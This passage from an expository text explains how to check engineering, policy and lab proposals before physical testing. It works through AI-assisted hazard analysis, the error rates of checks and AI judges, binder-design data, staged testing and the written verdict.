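A completed analysis form can still omit part of the system. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents an STPA tool that creates an entry for every command and every kind of unsafe action. The language model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip any. But the same model also writes the control structure from which the tool generates the entries. If the model leaves out a technician, the tool creates no entries for the technician's actions, and the finished form still looks complete.

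The tool can also compare analyses from several models. An early version matched entries by their labels, so it reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. Matching entries by meaning fixes most of these errors. But agreement between two analyses is still weak evidence that nothing is missing, because the comparison can't reveal a hazard that both omit.

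Wu and colleagues report that a Qwen model grading answers from other Qwen models agreed with human experts about as well as GPT-5.5 did when grading the same answers. This result seems more reassuring, but both graders had the experts' answers to compare with, and nobody has such answers for a new design.

A human reviewer can become dependent on the model too. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that people who start from an AI-written analysis spend most of their time checking its entries and look less for hazards outside it. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 70% of hazards and a model finds 60%. If they work independently and combine their lists, they find

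1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 88%.

If the engineer reads the model's list first and then finds only 20% of the hazards missing from it, together they find 68% of the hazards (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), slightly fewer than the engineer would alone. These percentages are illustrative. Siddique offers a theory and personal estimates, not measurements of safety engineers, but cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities.

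An engineer, or a model from another family if no engineer is available, should write a first list of ways the design could fail from the requirements and drawings. Whoever writes it should not see the generator's explanation of why the design is safe. Only then should anyone compare it with the generator's list. This precaution takes little effort. In the study by Nair and colleagues, the experts similarly agreed on their scores without seeing the models' scores.

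### Policies and experiment plans

Many policies fail because people gain by getting around them. Suppose a city charges 10 euros a day for driving into the centre and exempts taxis, and a taxi licence costs 600 euros a year. Anyone who drives in on more than 60 days a year saves money by getting a licence. If the fifth of drivers who make half of all trips do this, the city loses half its revenue from the charge, and those drivers no longer have that reason to drive less. The checker can simulate this failure by rerunning the traffic model with those drivers exempt.

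For each rule, the team can list the people it burdens, what they could easily change to avoid it, and how much they would gain. When Mexico City banned cars on certain weekdays according to their number plates in 1989, some households bought a second car with a different plate. The people who measure success also belong on the list. If the city counts cars at only ten places, a fall in the count may mean that drivers now use other streets.

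HAZOP and STPA also work for rules, such as a road charge. In HAZOP, the guide word "early" raises the possibility that drivers will arrive just before charging starts at seven o'clock. In STPA terms, the council gives the commands and the traffic counts are the feedback. If the counts arrive six months late and the council reviews the charge every three months, it may raise the charge twice before it sees the effect of the first increase, even though every office has done its job.

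The most important failure in an experiment plan is often at a step that nobody can repeat. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success. Without repeats, the plan succeeds about 60% of the time. If the laboratory can repeat each failed step once, the success rate rises to 97.5%. If one of the ten steps uses up the only sample and can't be repeated, the rate falls to about 93%, and that step accounts for most of the remaining risk. These figures assume that failures are independent, which is doubtful if the cause is a faulty furnace or a contaminated ingredient.

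A fallback has to avoid whatever made the first attempt fail. In Prein and colleagues' crystal project, eight of the 24 samples stuck to their crucibles. Keeping half of the powder in reserve would help only if the second attempt used a different crucible material or a lower temperature. Testing a small amount could reveal the problem before the laboratory uses the rest.

The plan also has to be safe for the people who carry it out. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* tested models on 404 realistic laboratory scenarios and found them far from reliable enough to be trusted with laboratory safety. Someone who knows the chemicals and equipment should therefore review each step before work starts, including what to do if the cooling, ventilation or power fails halfway through.

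## From a passed check to a physical test and a verdict

Suppose 1% of a generator's proposals would work, and a check passes 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, it passes 95 good ones and 495 bad ones, so a proposal that has passed works with a probability of

95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%.

A rejection is much more informative than a pass, since only 5 of the 9,410 rejected proposals would have worked. The check also saves laboratory time by reducing the number of physical tests needed to find one success from about 100 to about six.

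Odds are easier than percentages when there are several checks. Before the check, the odds that a proposal works are 1 to 99. A pass multiplies these odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the share of working proposals that pass divided by the share of non-working ones that pass, here 95/5 = 19. The odds become 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%. If a second check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, passing it multiplies the odds by 19 again, to 361 to 99, or about 78%.

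The assumption that the two checks are independent is doubtful. Suppose the second check repeats the first one's answer in some share of cases, because both leave out the same effect, and gives an independent answer in the rest.

| Share of cases in which the second check repeats the first | Chance that a proposal works after passing both |
|---|---|
| 0% | 78% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 100% | 16% |

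Even a small overlap removes much of the benefit, as it did for the two cooling pumps.

### Measuring the error rates

The 95% and 5% have to come from a record of earlier verdicts and their outcomes. Laboratories usually build only what has passed, so this record shows how many passes failed but not how many rejected proposals would have worked. Finding that out requires building a random sample of the rejects too, or testing proposals that another method selected. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* (2023) describes the second approach, applied to designed proteins. For each target, the team tested about 15,000 designs selected by older physical criteria and about 5,000 selected with the structure predictor AlphaFold2.

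Error rates estimated from only a few cases are very uncertain. If a check is tested on 60 proposals known to be bad and rejects them all, its false-pass rate could still be as high as 5%.

The choice of error rate also matters. In their survey of AI systems that write programs for robots, Li and colleagues recommend reporting the share of accepted attempts that actually failed. The usual false-pass rate is the share of failed attempts that the check accepted, and the two rates can move in opposite directions. In one experiment they describe, researchers improved a robot controller, and wrongly accepted failures of one kind, called hovers, fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts. But the share of hovers that the same judge accepted rose from 31% to 50%. Hovers had fallen from about 16% of attempts to under 2%, and those that remained were harder to recognise.

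### Designed proteins: thousands of checks with known outcomes

Some of the best data on how checks compare with outcomes comes from protein binders, which are small proteins designed to attach to a particular target protein, for example to block a receptor on a cell. Designers usually check a binder with a structure predictor such as AlphaFold, which computes how the two proteins would fit together and gives a confidence score for the result. They treat a high score as a sign that the binder will attach, although the program does not measure how strongly the proteins bind.

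In *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, Overath and colleagues (2025) collected 3,766 lab-tested designs for 15 targets. They ran every design through several predictors and compared more than 200 features with the lab results. The best single score was ipSAE from AlphaFold3, which rates the predictor's confidence in the relative position of the two proteins. Its average precision was 1.4 times that of ipAE, an older score in common use. Average precision measures how near the top of a ranking the designs that bind are. If two of ten designs bind and they rank first and fourth, average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

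*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) later reported the success rate for most of this collection. Of 3,532 designs for 13 targets, 391 (11%) bound. Other large tests had quite different results.

| Source | What counted as success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overath and colleagues' data, 13 targets | Binding | 391 of 3,532 | 11% |
| Bits to Binders competition, one target | Growth of immune cells that carry the binder | 707 of 12,000 | 6% |
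| Shanehsazzadeh, 15 targets | Binding | 354 of 1,320 | 27% |

*Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* reports that individual teams' success rates in the competition ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%. The rates in the table come from different targets and tests, so they are not a ranking of methods.

Shanehsazzadeh works at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Claude models chose the design tools, ran them and ranked the results without human input into the design decisions. Two outside laboratories measured the binding without knowing which model had produced a design or how it ranked. Of the designs ranked first for their target, 49% bound, compared with 28% of all designs in the same rankings, so the odds of binding were about 2.5 times as high for the top-ranked designs. This comparison understates how well the scores predict binding, because the models had already used them to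 discard weaker candidates.

*Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies* (2026) gives a similar figure. The researchers resampled tested antibody designs so that about 5% were binders, then kept the 20% with the best scores. With the best combination of score and predictor, 13.6% of the designs they kept were binders, and these made up 54% of all the binders. The filter therefore passed about 18% of the non-binders, so its likelihood ratio was 54/18, or 3. If only 1% of the designs would bind, a design that passed this filter would still have only about a 3% chance of binding. The filter nearly triples the number of binders found per laboratory test, but it is far weaker than the imaginary check with a ratio of 19.

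The base rate is also hard to know in advance. In Shanehsazzadeh's tests, it ranged from 72 binders out of 90 designs for one target to none out of 90 for another. The scores were little help in predicting this, since the median was between 0.68 and 0.70 for the three least successful targets and 0.72 for two successful ones.

Error rates measured on one target may not hold for the next. *Multiobjective VHH discovery through integrated high-throughput screening and AlphaFold3-guided structural prioritization* used the same AlphaFold3 threshold for antibody fragments against several toxins. For one toxin, 35 of the 36 fragments above the threshold did bind. In another data set, the program picked 22 fragments as binding only one toxin, and just 1 of those picks was correct.

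Adding more predictors has limited benefit. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared several on a large set of designs that nobody had filtered with AlphaFold before testing. Each predictor's top 1% contained largely different binders, and few binders appeared in every predictor's top 1%. A laboratory that requires all predictors to agree would therefore reject most of the designs that work. If it can afford more tests, it should test the top designs from each predictor. If it needs a single ranking, averaging the predictors' scores can help. On the data from Overath and colleagues, averaging the scores of three newer predictors gave an average precision of 0.66, compared with 0.55 for AlphaFold3 alone.

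Laboratory results contain errors too. Shanehsazzadeh's two laboratories agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. He combined their results using a rule written after both had reported, though he applied it to every design in the same way. If a check seems to be wrong 10% of the time, some of those apparent errors may therefore be mistakes in the measurement.

### Who decides whether a physical test succeeded

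*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 150 ways of deciding whether a robot did its task. It compares them on *availability*, meaning how easily, early and often they can give a verdict, and *credibility*, meaning how much a high score reveals about the task. Having a person watch the robot is expensive but comes closest to what the task requires. A fixed rule is easy to apply and repeatable, but its verdict is only as good as the rule and the measurements it uses. A trained model can judge almost any video, though it may fail on scenes unlike its training data. The robot's own uncertainty signals are very easy to obtain, but they describe the robot's model rather than the task. The review concludes that credibility falls as availability rises. This is a pattern across the literature, so a particular check may still be both easy to run and credible.

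*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how reliably 13 vision-language models, a popular kind of judge, could tell from recordings whether a robot had succeeded at a task. The recordings covered 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the successes judged correctly and the failures judged correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. On assembly tasks that depend on whether two parts are touching, no model scored above 0.60. Most models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general ones. The test did not include the largest models of 2026, which may do better.

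An accuracy of 0.77 can badly distort a reported success rate. Suppose a robot succeeds in 10% of its attempts and the judge is right 77% of the time on both successes and failures. The judge will report

0.10 × 0.77 + 0.90 × 0.23 ≈ 28%.

The real distortion may be worse, because when judges are wrong, they tend to pass failures. Li and colleagues mention one judge that accepted 61 of 101 failed runs. Another matched the true outcome at 93% of 90 checkpoints, but all its errors were false passes.

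A majority vote of the three best models in *FailBench* scored 0.78, and the best one alone scored 0.76. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have scored about 0.82. On the assembly tasks, the vote scored only 0.55. Four of the sources had also recorded force or sound, which the models did not receive. Adding a sensor that measures contact directly would probably help more than adding a third model to judge the same video.

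Fixed rules need checking as well. Li and colleagues describe an audit of seven robot simulation benchmarks that found 22 bugs. One rule counted a bottle knocked off the table as placed in a bin. After the auditors made corrections, one method's success rate on part of a benchmark rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, moving the method from last place to first.

Despite such cases, researchers seldom measure how often their judges are wrong. Li and colleagues compared twelve benchmarks and systems, and three of them reported this error rate. Most results for AI systems that write robot programs also come from simulation alone, so nobody knows how many of the programs that passed would work on a real robot.

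In comparisons with physical tests, simulators often rank robot controllers correctly. One learned video simulator's scores had a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard across eight controllers. But a correct ranking does not establish that any controller meets an acceptance criterion. Another simulator ranked controllers well but underestimated how often they succeeded. For a criterion such as "succeeds in at least 90% of attempts", the checker needs some paired trials, in which the simulator and the real robot attempt the same task from the same starting position.

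### Testing in stages

Physical testing usually starts with single parts and ends with a few units in ordinary use. Each stage should settle a question that would be dangerous or expensive to leave for the next. The limits below are examples for the 1,000-litre tank discussed earlier, filled with the resin that gives off heat as it thickens.

| Stage | Test | Required before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
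| Component | Start each pump 3,000 times; measure the heat released by a few grams of resin | No failed starts; heat release known to within 10% |
| Scale model | Let the resin thicken in vessels of 1 and 10 litres | Temperatures within 2 degrees of the prediction at both sizes |
| Prototype | Run the full-size tank, first with water, then with resin and nobody nearby | Resin stays below its safe limit, even with a stuck sensor |
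| Limited deployment | Use one tank at one site for six months | No unexplained shutdowns; staff follow the cleaning procedure |

The pumps need so many starts because finding rare failures takes many tests, which are only affordable for cheap parts. If a pump starts 3,000 times without failing, its failure rate is very probably below 1 in 1,000 starts. Twenty successful runs of the whole tank would only show that it fails in less than about 14% of runs.

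A scale model can mislead because not everything shrinks in proportion. The resin produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through the surface. A 1,000-litre tank is ten times as wide as a 1-litre vessel of the same shape, so each litre has a tenth of the surface to cool it. If the small vessel settles 5 degrees above its surroundings, the tank would settle about 50 degrees above at the same reaction rate. But the resin reacts faster when it is warm, so the tank would get even hotter, and its temperature might not settle at all. A team that tested only the small vessel and expected the same 5 degrees in the tank could cause a fire.

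Two sizes allow a better test. If the temperature rise grows in proportion to the width, the 10-litre vessel should settle about 11 degrees above its surroundings. Suppose it settles 20 degrees above them instead, which is still safe for that vessel. The team should still stop, because the model it would use to predict the full-size tank is wrong. Someone should therefore write down the simulator's prediction before every stage. Each result then tests both the design and the simulator, and extends the simulator's domain of validity if it matches the prediction.

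The prototype stage should include the faults from the failure analysis, especially those the simulator could not represent, such as a stopped stirrer. Limited deployment should test everything that depends on the surroundings. For example, Li and colleagues cite a robot controller that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, but failed all 8 attempts from the same starting positions after people had reorganised the laboratory.

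New medicines go through similar stages, from binding in a dish to tests in cells, animals and people. A stage is informative only if its test subject resembles the next one in the relevant way. Shanehsazzadeh's laboratories tested 233 binders for a human target against the mouse version, and 130 attached to it. The other 103 did not, so testing them in ordinary mice would show little about whether blocking the human target helps.

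### Proposals that nobody can try first

Some proposals, such as a national pension reform or a single large chemical plant, cannot be tested with a full-size prototype because they are carried out only once. The people responsible can still divide such a proposal into steps and start with the ones they can reverse.

Suppose a plant costs 500 million euros, would be worth 800 million if it worked, and has a 60% chance of working. Building it all at once has an expected result of

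0.6 × 800 − 500 = −20 million.

Now suppose the owner can build one section for 50 million of that sum and run it first. The section works in 65% of cases, and if it does, the whole plant has a 90% chance of working. The owner spends the other 450 million only in those cases:

0.65 × (0.9 × 800 − 450) − 50 ≈ +125 million.

Testing a section first helps only because the project can be stopped if the test reveals a fault. There is no gain if the section cannot reveal the likely fault. For example, a three-month trial provides little evidence about corrosion that takes five years to develop.

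A government can test a policy by introducing it district by district in random order. The districts still waiting show what would have happened without the change. This works for a new way of training job seekers, but not for an interest rate, which applies to the whole country at once, or when people can easily move their business to the next district.

Any such plan needs a stopping rule that everyone accepts before the plan starts. For the city that charges drivers, the rule might be to end the charge unless traffic across the boundary has fallen by at least 15% after six months, compared with a similar city. The rule should also specify who counts the traffic, who decides, and who pays to remove the equipment. A separate limit on harm, such as slower ambulances, should apply from the first day.

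The dates on which officials check the figures matter as much as the threshold. If they check every week and declare success the first time the figures look good, the result will often be due to chance. Li and colleagues cite a simulation of robot testing in which stopping as soon as an ordinary statistical test gave a positive result led to accepting 16% of the changes that had no real benefit, about three times the intended rate. Some statistical methods allow for repeated checks, and they can also reduce the number of trials needed. One of them needed 598 trials for a comparison that took 2,000 under a fixed plan.

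Some steps that seem reversible can't be fully undone in practice. A city can abolish a charge, but it can't bring back the shops that closed because of it. Nobody can recover a long-lived chemical once it has spread, so a stopping rule is useless. In such cases the verdict depends mostly on the simulator and on tests of parts. The checker should ask for stronger validation and wider margins, or advise against going ahead.

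### The written verdict

A verdict is useful to someone else only if it shows what the checker examined. Each claim should get its own verdict, because different claims in one proposal can get all three verdicts. The example below is for the water tank with the 100-kilowatt heater, and the record of earlier tanks is invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claims tested, with verdicts | 1,000 litres of water go from 20 °C to 80 °C within an hour: not refuted (42 minutes). The temperature then stays within one degree: not refuted. The tank is safe if its sensor sticks: refuted, because the water boils. The tank also works with resin: outside what the check can judge. |
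| Assumptions | The heater delivers its full power, the stirrer mixes the water completely, and the sensor responds without delay. |
| Simulator and domain of validity | One equation for the water temperature, compared with measurements between 20 °C and 80 °C with the stirrer running. |
| Effects left out | Boiling, a falling water level, a cold layer at the bottom, corrosion of the coil. |
| Error rates | All 12 earlier tanks that passed this check worked, so up to about 22% of passes could still be false. Nobody has built a rejected design. |
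| Number of designs tried | Three, all with the same simulator. |
| What would change the verdict | A measured heater output below 70 kilowatts, or a difference of more than one degree between the top and bottom of the tank. |

The number of designs is included because of the optimiser's curse. The last entry should name an observation that someone can make, preferably a cheap one. Here, a power meter and two thermometers are enough, and their readings could overturn the verdict within the first hour of the first run.

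The entry on error rates will often be the weakest. If the checker has no record, they should write "unknown" so that a reader can decide how much to spend on physical tests. After those tests, the checker should add the outcome to the same document, even if the proposal failed. The next verdict based on that simulator will then draw on results from 13 earlier tanks instead of 12.
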